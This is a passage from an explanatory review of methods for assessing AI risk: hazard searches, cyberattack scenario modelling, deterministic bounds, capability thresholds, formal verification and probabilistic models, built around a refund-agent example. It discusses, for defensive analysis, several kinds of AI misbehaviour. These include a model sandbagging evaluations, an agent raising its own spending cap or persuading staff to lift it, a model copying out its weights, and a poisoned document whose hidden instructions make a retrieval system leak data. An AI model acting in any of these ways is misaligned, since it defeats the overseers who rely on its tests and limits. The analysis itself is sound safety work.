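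The reply works only after someone has found the interaction, and STPA helps more with finding it. Some hazards are also hard to represent as events. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-ties partly because these methods assume an identifiable trigger, while people might lose control of AI gradually, as reviewers come to trust an agent and check less of its work. But different analysts using STPA can draw different control loops for the same system and identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues present their results as one defensible application of the method.

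### Searching for hazards

Every technique so far needs a starting point, such as a harm, an initiating event or a command. With a general-purpose AI system, the analyst may not know which ones to choose. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore begin with a structured search, in which assessors work through four categories:

- capabilities, or what the system can do, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, or what it knows about, such as biology or software flaws;
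- affordances, or what its surroundings allow it to do, such as browsing the internet or making payments;
- impact domains, or where harm would occur, such as people's health, infrastructure or ecosystems.

Scenarios start from capabilities, knowledge or affordances and end in an impact domain. Each of these categories is divided into narrower headings, and assessors use three exercises to look for hazards under each heading.

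In bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level and holds the others fixed. For example, the assessor might keep the refund agent's skills the same but imagine that the retailer connects it to every tool it could plausibly need. If the agent could then change delivery addresses, anyone who tricked it could steal goods as well as money.

Another exercise is to separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by competence. An agent that misreads a receipt is failing at its job, but one that the retailer rewards for closing claims quickly might learn that approving everything is the fastest way, and so succeed at something the retailer doesn't want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and think ordinary tests are worse at catching it, because those tests mostly look for known kinds of failure.

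Assessors also examine pairs of aspects. The refund agent's knowledge of the fraud-detection rules may be harmless on its own, as may its ability to email customers, but together they would let it tell a fraudster which claims will get through.

The assessors then trace each hazard forward to a harm, and harms back to their possible sources. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI system looks up answers in a collection of documents, and an attacker adds a document with hidden instructions. Later the system retrieves that document while handling a routine query, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. An assessor working backward from the leak would also have to consider who can add documents.

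Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands. The search lets a reviewer see which headings nobody examined. But assessors can examine a heading and still miss a hazard under it, and PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, from the same project, warns that fixed categories may narrow assessors' thinking. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to later studies to measure how much of the hazard space their method covers.

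### Cutting 560 combinations down to nine

A broad search produces far more scenarios than anyone can analyse in detail. SaferAI, a research organisation that models AI risk, faced this problem with cyberattacks. In its method, Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). With five levels of actor, from amateurs to the most capable states, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven vectors, there are 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations.

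The team behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* first merged the sectors into four groups of similar targets. It also replaced some vectors with fuller descriptions, because a method such as phishing is only one step of an attack. It then applied four rules:

- favour scenarios that have been common in the past;
- remove unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure;
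- keep only those in which AI should give attackers more than negligible help;
- remove near-duplicates.

Nine scenarios remained:

| Level of attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | phishing |
| 2 | data theft; break-ins by brokers who sell access to networks |
| 3 | denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| 4 | sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large infrastructure sites |
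| 5 (most capable states) | espionage |

The small and large versions would be nearly identical for most purposes, but the team kept both to find out whether AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

To break each scenario into steps, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. The team left out a tactic if failing at it would not ruin the attack, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at all the rest. It had also considered attack trees, which are like fault trees drawn from the attacker's side, but an attack tree describes one particular network. No single network represents all small firms, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many values.

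Murray and colleagues explain why the steps should be neither too broad nor too narrow. A narrow step is easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to a benchmark. But each expert may picture a different way of carrying it out, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack. With a broad step, such as "gets into the network", experts can allow for routes that nobody has written down.

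### What the selection rules miss

The first rule favours familiar attacks such as ransomware, and Murray and colleagues admit this bias. Experts had suggested less familiar attacks, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm. Murray and colleagues reply that their models look only 12 months ahead and that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. This is reasonable if "small" refers to the number of attacks, but less so if it refers to expected harm, because one very damaging attack can account for most of the expected harm even if it is unlikely.

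The rule about AI's help excludes scenarios in which the analysts expected AI to make little difference, so they cannot use the models to check that expectation. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios is also less informative, since the analysts chose those scenarios partly because they expected AI to help.

Other omissions come from the structure of the models. A combination of actor, target and vector requires someone who intends to attack, so it excludes agents that cause damage by mistake and accidents like the empty box. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method suits diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market. Each scenario could have included a "leak" term, a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route outside the model, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios does the same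 for a whole list. A model with neither gives unlisted events no weight. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth for depth, so the sum of the nine results would not be the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

No technique can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but comparing independent lists can give a rough idea of what is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are missing from both lists. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same scenarios, which is most likely when a harm has no precedent.

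Catastrophic loss of control over AI is the clearest example of such a harm. Carlucci and colleagues note that it has never happened and that no established framework breaks it down into steps an analyst could quantify. A rule that favours past prevalence would exclude it, however severe it might be. Analysts can avoid this by reserving some places on the list for scenarios chosen for severity alone, even if their likelihood is still unknown.

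## Deterministic analysis

A deterministic analysis uses only scenarios that the analyst has chosen for their severity, and checks each one against a fixed limit.

### The procedure

Touzet and colleagues describe how established industries apply the method. In outline, the analyst has to:

1. choose a few severe but credible cases, such as a sudden break in a reactor's cooling pipe;
2. assume pessimistic conditions, such as slow operators, and one further failure of safety equipment;
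3. predict the system's response from engineering principles, or test it;
4. compare the response with the acceptance criterion, such as a maximum fuel temperature or radiation dose;
5. record a pass or a fail.

Nuclear engineers call the chosen cases design-basis accidents. The plant passes the broken-pipe case if its emergency cooling prevents core damage even when the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time.

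The single-failure rule requires a system to stay safe when any one part of it fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) quotes a typical safety goal of this kind: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Under this rule, designers must install a backup pump even if nobody knows how often the main one breaks. The rule gives less protection against common causes, where one event disables several parts, such as a flood that stops both pumps. An analyst who considers the failure of only one pump at a time will miss the flood's effect.

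The safety margin is the gap between the predicted result and the limit. If the fuel would reach 1,000°C in the worst case and the limit is 1,200°C, the margin is 200°C. Pessimistic assumptions add a hidden margin, because real conditions will usually be milder. This approach works well when the analyst knows which assumptions are pessimistic. In a reactor, more heat is worse, but an AI agent's worst behaviour is not always so clear.

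Other industries use the same method with different kinds of evidence. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. For certification, it accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, and so excludes probability estimates. But Touzet and colleagues also mention a study that used probabilities to assess fires in new lithium-ion batteries, for which the usual evidence did not yet exist. AI developers usually lack such evidence too.

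Bank regulators run stress tests, in which a bank must show that it could withstand a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. Carpenter points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) that the US government has for years required insurers to do something similar by pricing hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. Pricing a fixed event gives the size of the loss but not its likelihood. It becomes a full deterministic analysis only if someone also sets a limit, such as the capital insurers have available to pay claims.

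When a system passes a deterministic analysis, the harm stays below the limit in the listed cases as long as the stated assumptions hold. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand deterministic proof for them. But a pass cannot show that a probability is zero, because an unlisted case may occur or an assumption may be false.

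### A bound on the refund agent's losses

Suppose the retailer can afford to lose $100,000 to a faulty agent, and makes this its acceptance criterion. In the chosen case, the agent approves every fraudulent claim and only the cap of $50,000 a day still works. If *C* is the cap and *d* is the number of days until staff find the fault, the loss can be at most

L = C × d

| Days until staff find the fault | Largest loss | Result |
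|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | pass |
| 2 | $100,000 | pass, with no margin |
| 3 | $150,000 | fail |

The calculation depends only on the cap and how quickly staff react, not on the agent's 2% error rate or the number of fraudsters. If the one person who checks the accounts is away for a long weekend, a three-day delay is a reasonable assumption and the system fails. The retailer could lower the cap to $30,000, which would limit a three-day loss to $90,000 but delay legitimate refunds on busy days.

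If the cap resets at midnight, a fault that lasts from noon to noon covers parts of two days and can cost $100,000. The retailer can avoid this by applying the cap to any 24-hour period.

The agent may also lose more money through a fault that staff overlook than by approving everything, which they would probably notice. An agent that let through two $5,000 frauds a day might escape notice for 60 days and lose $600,000. The analyst therefore cannot base *d* on the time staff need to spot an obvious fault. It would be safer to pay refunds from an account that holds at most $100,000 and that a person refills only after checking recent payments. The loss between checks then cannot exceed $100,000, however long the fault lasts. The account would also help satisfy the single-failure rule, since it would still limit the loss if the cap failed.

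The bound fails if the agent can change the cap, because *C* is then no longer a fixed number. An agent with access to the payment settings might raise the cap without bad intent, for example because the cap was blocking legitimate refunds and the agent had been told to clear a backlog. The bound also fails if the agent can send replacement goods or issue store credit that the cap does not count.

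### Capability thresholds

The most common deterministic rules for AI are in companies' safety frameworks, which require adequate safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a "High" threshold for capabilities that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold for capabilities that could create unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI can apply either threshold without estimating how many people will misuse the model, but it does consider likelihood when it judges the safeguards.

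According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Treating an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold is the kind of pessimistic assumption that a deterministic analysis calls for.

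The safeguards slowed development and required more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation it covered. The company attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that an attacker who compromises one service cannot reach the internet through that service alone, a new requirement that resembles the single-failure rule.

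The frameworks are less precise than a reactor's acceptance criteria. "Sufficiently minimized" is not a measurable limit, and OpenAI did not set every requirement in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI defined many of the stronger requirements only after the Hugging Face incident.

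Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, says that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a clear pass rule, which allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold (in effect, a safety margin) or if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, instead gives a central place to published risk reports and outside reviews of them. A news summary, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, adds that the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a pass-or-fail rule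 because, while an engineer can compare a temperature with a limit, specialists may disagree about whether a set of test scores means that a model can help a novice make a weapon.

### Worst-case testing

A developer can act as the attacker instead of predicting what an attacker could do with a model. OpenAI did this in a 2025 study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, and the study follows the steps of a deterministic analysis quite closely.

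OpenAI chose the case of a skilled attacker who had strong training infrastructure and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals to nearly zero. For biology, it then trained the model to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It compared the resulting model with o3, which was below the High threshold.

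In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average. The safety margin therefore came mostly from the distance between o3 and the High threshold, and nobody had quantified that distance. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach High.

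Some of the assumptions were not pessimistic. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were fairly small and its tools simple. It also did not restore the dangerous biology documents that it had filtered out of the original training data, though an attacker might. The result sets an upper bound only on what an attacker could have done with the methods of August 2025. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so attackers with the same budget will later be able to use better methods on it.

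OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what people could already download. A relative criterion can allow capability to increase gradually over successive releases. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the best model already available, every release passes but the level rises by 20 points. OpenAI warns that a series of small steps could reach High or Critical capability, and therefore recommends considering absolute risk as well.

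### Arguments that a model lacks an ability

If a scenario requires an ability that the model lacks, the model cannot carry out the scenario, however many people try to misuse it. The cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study supports this kind of argument. OpenAI placed its models in five simulated computer networks, where they had to combine several steps into a complete attack. None succeeded without hints. OpenAI reasons that failure strongly indicates that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, although success would not have proved High capability.

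Because a human attacker could supply the hints, the result is better evidence about a model acting alone than about a person using one. Repeated attempts also weaken the argument. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of professional-level security exercises. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, where defenders could notice, but it might not deter a well-funded group privately searching public source code for flaws.

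These arguments also go out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that all the models it had evaluated were meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. A year later its models had reached High, and the company could no longer rule out Critical. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests for each new model, and sometimes for an old model when better tools become available.

### Formal proof

Tests can cover only some of the situations that a system may meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues for mathematical guarantees instead. It notes that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. It compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

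The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, much like an acceptance criterion. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the strongest version, the proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to choose which cases to analyse. Weaker versions only bound the probability of harm, so they are partly probabilistic.

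The world model is the hardest part to get right. For an agent that only pays refunds, a few rules about accounts could be enough. For an agent that can email anyone or write software, the model would have to cover how people and other computers react. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that harm and causation are difficult to define formally. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews research on the world models that AI systems use for planning and concludes that accurate predictions do not make such a system safe. Errors in what it observes or remembers can still lead to unsafe decisions. Even a logically valid proof would guarantee nothing about the real system if it relied on a mistaken world model.

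Formal verification has so far succeeded mostly in conventional software. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions provably correct programs already in use in cryptography, operating systems and compilers. In a US defence research programme, seL4, a formally verified operating system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann cites this success in *Safeguarded AI* but adds that the work of proving has historically grown too fast as systems get larger.

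Ammann directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026 she thought a timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools, and is focusing first on cybersecurity.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a more direct result for AI agents. It proves safety properties of PocketFlow, a small piece of software that connects an AI model to files and tools. The proof doesn't cover the model itself, which may request actions of four fixed types in any order. Whatever the model requests, PocketFlow reads only files in an approved folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and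 a program checked each part in about two seconds.

A proof of the refund cap shows how this works. Let *S* be the total refunded so far in a day, and *C* the cap. The payment software pays a refund of amount *a* only if S + a ≤ C.

1. At the start of the day S = 0, so S ≤ C.
2. If S ≤ C before a request and the software pays it, the new total is S + a, which the rule keeps at or below *C*.
3. If the software refuses the request, *S* doesn't change.

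By induction, *S* never exceeds *C*, whatever the agent asks for. A more intelligent agent faces the same limit.

But the proof is about *S*, and *S* may not equal the money that has left the retailer. If the software accepts negative amounts, the agent could enter a refund of −$50,000. This lowers *S* without bringing any money back, so the agent can then pay out another $50,000. The proof is still valid, but the retailer has proved the wrong property, because the specification should also have required *a* to be positive.

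Moon and Varshney found that when the AI writing their specifications could see the program's code, it sometimes left part of a specification empty, so that a safety rule was true only because it applied to nothing. None of their automatic checks caught this. They also assume that every effect the agent has on the outside world goes through the software they verified. Their proof doesn't cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or whether the model tells the truth.

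### Whether external limits are enough

Touzet and colleagues argue that deterministic analysis fits AI poorly because nobody can list every case, models find ways around rules, and some catastrophes cannot be tested. However, the results for PocketFlow and the refund cap suggest that engineers can limit what a model can affect even if they cannot predict what it will do.

The reply works best against the problem of incomplete lists. The refund calculation does not list the ways the agent could be fooled, because the cap covers all of them. The analyst needs only a complete list of the ways money can leave, which the retailer controls. That list is much harder to complete when an agent can run any command on a computer. Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee is then no stronger than the limits on those commands. A chatbot's main output is text, and no cap limits what a person does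 with accurate instructions for making a weapon. Open-weight models have no dependable external limits, because users run them on their own machines.

A model that finds ways around rules is less of a threat to a limit it cannot alter. An agent may not learn from training to respect a $100,000 spending limit, but it cannot spend more than that from an account that holds only $100,000. Limits enforced by software are weaker because the software may have flaws. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A model with Critical capability would, by definition, be able to find such flaws in well-defended systems, so software limits are least dependable for the most capable models. An agent might also persuade an employee to raise the limit, so a deterministic analysis should assume that the agent succeeds and require a second limit that the employee cannot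 change.

Engineers assess whether a reactor's cooling would prevent a meltdown by testing the parts and calculating what they can't test. Testers can examine an external limit on an AI model in a similar way. They replace the model with a program that deliberately tries every forbidden action, so they don't have to wait for the model to misbehave.

To bound the harm, an analyst also needs the greatest possible harm per hour and the longest time before someone stops the model. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or else they should pause the activity. This suggests a maximum of about an hour, but only if the monitors detect the activity. Nobody has a credible figure for the harm that a highly capable model could do in that hour, and if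 the model copied itself to computers elsewhere, the time would have no limit.

An analyst can still set a limit on an earlier step. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that define it, occupy one terabyte, and the hardware lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the data centre. Copying the weights out would take at least 100 days. If the model could compress them to a tenth of their size, copying would take at least 10 days, so a weekly inspection that reliably detected the copying would catch it before it finished.

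## Probabilistic modelling

The retailer can use a deterministic analysis to find the most it could lose to a faulty agent, but it needs a probabilistic model to estimate how much it should expect to lose in an ordinary year.

### The risk equation

The simplest probabilistic model multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly harm = frequency × probability × loss

Anterola and colleagues' formula for cyberattacks has the same form, with the number of attempts as the frequency. For the refund agent, the frequency is the number of fraudulent claims, and the probability combines the agent's approval rate with the second check's miss rate:

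2,400 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $24,000 a year

This corresponds to 4.8 successful frauds a year.

Security teams know the equation from factor analysis of information risk (FAIR), a widely used method for expressing cyber risk in money. FAIR splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. Frequency depends on the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds, which depends on the attacker's ability relative to the strength of the defences. Size includes direct costs, such as the refunded money, and secondary costs from other people's reactions, such as fines or lost customers.

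Murray and colleagues also split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI may draw new people into crime, which raises the first number, and let existing criminals work faster, which raises the second. The split also matters for defence. Ten fraudsters making 240 claims each produce the same 2,400 claims as 240 fraudsters making ten each, but the retailer could stop the first group by closing ten accounts.

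### Combining the steps of a scenario

When a scenario needs every step to succeed (an AND gate), the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Each one has to be conditional on success so far:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Small errors in the estimated probability of each step compound over a long chain. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 11% of the time. If experts underestimate the chance of each step as 72%, their estimate for the whole attack falls below 4%.

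When any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all (an OR gate), the analyst works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For example, an attacker might have a 30% chance of getting into a network through a deceptive email and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker gets in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Adding the two chances would give 50%, because it double-counts the cases in which both routes work.

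Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE gate, for cases where taking one route rules out the others. Their example is a thief who can smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or on an insider's USB stick, but not both, because of the risk of exposure. The overall probability of success is the average of the routes' probabilities, weighted by how often attackers choose each. If the attacker in the example above had to choose one route and picked each half the time, the chance of getting in would be 25%, compared with 30% for an attacker who always picked the better route.

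If two routes share a later step, the analyst should include that step only once. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a system, with success chances of 30% and 20%, so the chance that at least one works is 44%. Once inside, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding anything worth stealing. The attack then succeeds 44% × 50% = 22% of the time. Treating the routes as two complete attacks, with chances of 15% and 10%, would give 23.5%, which is too high because it allows the attacker two separate chances at the shared step.

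A leak term covers the routes that the analyst left out. If *q* is the chance that an unlisted route works, the OR rule becomes

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the example, a 5% leak raises the attacker's chance of success only from 44% to 47%. But if defenders cut the chance of success on each of the two listed routes to 1%, the attacker's overall chance falls to 2% without the leak and only to about 7% with it. SaferAI's choice to set the leak to zero therefore causes little error when the listed routes are fairly likely to succeed, but it can make good defences look much better than they are.

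### From single values to distributions

Analysts do not know that the approval rate is exactly 2%, so they replace each single value with a probability distribution, usually based on expert judgement where data are scarce. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can be strongly skewed in either direction. Its two parameters behave like counts of events and non-events. If the agent approved 10 of 500 fraudulent test claims, a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 490 has a mean of 2%, with about 95% of its probability between 1% and 3.4%.

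For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, which planners developed to estimate how long the tasks in a project would take. It is a stretched Beta distribution with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, and its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the retailer thinks 2,400 claims a year is most likely, but the number could be anywhere from 1,200 to 6,000. The mean is then (1,200 + 4 × 2,400 + 6,000) / 6 = 2,800 claims, and the expected loss rises from $24,000 to $28,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that experts tend to report the most likely value even when asked for an average. Multiplying their best guesses would therefore understate the risk whenever the range of possible values extends further above the best guess than below it.

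SaferAI's experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A program then searches for the distribution that best matches these answers, though the match can be imperfect. In SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small firms, the step of running malicious code on the victim's machines has a most likely success rate of 50%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 90%. The fitted Beta distribution cannot match all three numbers, because a Beta distribution that peaks at 50% is symmetric, while this interval extends 30 points below 50% and 40 points above it.

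### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying distributions by hand is rarely possible, so analysts let a computer do it by repetition. For the refund agent, a Monte Carlo simulation has four steps:

1. Draw one value from the distribution of each input, for example 2,950 claims, an approval rate of 1.7%, a miss rate of 12% and a loss of $5,000.
2. Put these values into the risk equation, which here gives $30,090.
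3. Record the result and start again, perhaps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results. Their average estimates the expected loss, and the 500th highest marks the level that only 5% of the results exceed.

To estimate uplift, the analyst runs the simulation once with AI's help and once without it.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty in a model's inputs through to the result, but it adds no information. Touzet and colleagues are therefore too generous in recommending it as a way to compensate for scarce data, and they themselves warn of "garbage in, garbage out". The method is also inefficient for rare events. In 10,000 runs, an outcome with a probability of 1% will turn up about 100 times, which is enough for a decent estimate, but one with a probability of one in 100,000 will probably not turn up at all.

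When several experts have given estimates, SaferAI picks one expert at random for each run and uses only that expert's estimates. Suppose an attack requires two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each a 50% chance. Using one expert per run, the attack's chance of success is either 1% or 25%, which averages to 13%. If the program chose an expert separately for each step, some runs would combine 10% with 50%, and the average would fall to 9%. SaferAI's procedure preserves the tendency of experts who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others.

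### Average harm and actual harm

The loop above draws uncertain rates and calculates the average harm that would result, but it doesn't simulate individual years. If the retailer averages 4.8 successful frauds a year and they succeed independently, about one year in 20 will have at most one success, and about one in 40 will have ten or more, with a loss of at least $50,000.

SaferAI's models have only this one loop, so all the spread in their results is epistemic uncertainty about the average, not aleatory variability. Murray and colleagues give "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of a claim their method could support. Strictly, the single loop supports X% confidence that the *average* yearly damage exceeds $Y.

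The difference is small for common attacks, because random variation largely averages out over thousands of incidents, but it is very large for rare, severe attacks. If a type of sabotage succeeds about once in ten years and costs $1 billion each time, the average loss is $100 million a year. A single loop with well-known inputs would show a narrow peak around $100 million, although no actual year would cost that amount.

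To add year-to-year variation, the analyst puts a second loop inside the first. The outer loop draws a set of rates, as before. The inner loop keeps those rates fixed and simulates many years, drawing the number of successful frauds and the loss from each. The following table shows what the inner loop would find for three approval rates that the outer loop might draw, with the other inputs at their original values:

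| Approval rate | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing $50,000 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12,000 | 0.02% |
| 2% | $24,000 | 2.5% |
| 4% | $48,000 | 49% |

If the retailer gives these rates weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, its overall chance of losing $50,000 or more is about 14%. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the true rate is 4%, so the retailer could learn a lot from more tests. If the 14% had come from ordinary bad luck instead, testing would not help and the retailer would do better to buy insurance.

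Touzet and colleagues describe Paté-Cornell's six-level scale for how fully an analysis treats uncertainty. At level 0 the analyst only names the hazard, and at level 1 the analyst finds the worst case. At level 4 a single risk curve combines the two kinds of uncertainty, as the retailer's 14% does, and at level 5 a family of curves shows them separately, as the table does. Touzet and colleagues advise aiming for the higher levels when a decision about AI has high stakes. Two loops need more computation, since 1,000 sets of rates with 1,000 simulated years each take a million runs. Murray and colleagues list the second loop as a possible extension, which they say they left out to keep the method simple and easy to interpret.

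### When failures go together

So far the calculation has assumed that the second check is as good at catching claims that fooled the agent as it is at catching any others. Suppose instead that 10% of the fraudulent claims come from skilled fraudsters, who are better at getting past both:

| Fraudster | Share of claims | Agent approves | Second check misses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.0605 |
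| Other | 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| All | 100% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0065 |

The average approval rate is still 0.02 and the average miss rate is still 0.10, so separate tests of the agent and the second check would give the same results as before. But a fraudulent claim now gets past both with probability

0.1 × 0.11 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0065

The simple product was 0.002. The expected loss rises from $24,000 to 2,400 × 0.0065 × $5,000 = $78,000 a year.

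An analyst could easily overlook this dependence, because the correlation between "the agent approves" and "the check misses" is only about 0.11, which would count as negligible in many fields. But both failures are rare, so even a weak correlation multiplies the small chance that they coincide.

The loss could range from zero, if the second check caught every claim that fooled the agent, to $240,000, if it caught none of them and the joint rate were 0.02. The two average rates don't determine where in this range the loss falls, so the retailer has to measure the joint rate directly, by passing the claims that fool the agent on to the second check and counting how many get through.

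### Bayesian networks

A better model includes the cause of the dependence. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The arrows must not form a loop. For the refund agent, "fraudster's skill" has arrows to "agent approves" and "check misses", and both of these have arrows to "retailer pays". The analyst then gives every node a probability rule:

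- A fraudster is skilled with probability 10%.
- The agent approves with probability 0.11 if the fraudster is skilled and 0.01 if not.
- The check misses with probability 0.55 if the fraudster is skilled and 0.05 if not.
- The retailer pays if the agent approves and the check misses.

Calculating from causes to effects gives 0.0065, as in the table. The analyst can also reason from effects to causes. Once the agent has approved a fraudulent claim, the chance that its sender is skilled rises from 10% to

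0.1 × 0.11 / 0.02 = 55%

The check's miss rate for such claims is therefore 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.325, more than three times its average. The retailer can also use the network to decide where to spend money. Skilled fraudsters account for 93% of the successful frauds, so stopping all the others would save only $5,400 of the $78,000.

SaferAI models each of its cyberattack scenarios as a Bayesian network. The AI model's benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success of each attack step and the damage. The analyst can fix a score or, if the model's ability is uncertain, assign probabilities to several. Each run of the simulation samples the top nodes first, then samples each lower node from a distribution that depends on the values above it.

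Murray and colleagues chose this approach after considering several others. Fault trees and event trees are easy to read but handle shared causes badly, and methods that represent uncertain probabilities as intervals can need a lot of computation. They kept small trees inside their networks, where the trees work well. The networks are far from complete, because the number of probabilities to estimate grows very quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

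The model lacks an arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose fraud is equally likely to be hard, with 1,200 claims a year and a success rate of 0.1%, or easy, with 3,600 claims and a success rate of 0.3%. The averages are 2,400 claims and 0.2%, as in the original calculation. Multiplying these averages gives 4.8 successful frauds a year, but the expected number is six, so the product is 20% too low.

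A common cause can also affect many risk models at once. All of SaferAI's risk models take benchmark scores as inputs. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the AI model deliberately performed badly, all of these risk models would underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this possibility to the network, it would outweigh any other parameter. A retailer would face a smaller version of this problem if it used the same test claims to evaluate its agent, its second check and its fraud alarms.

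### Copulas and Markov chains

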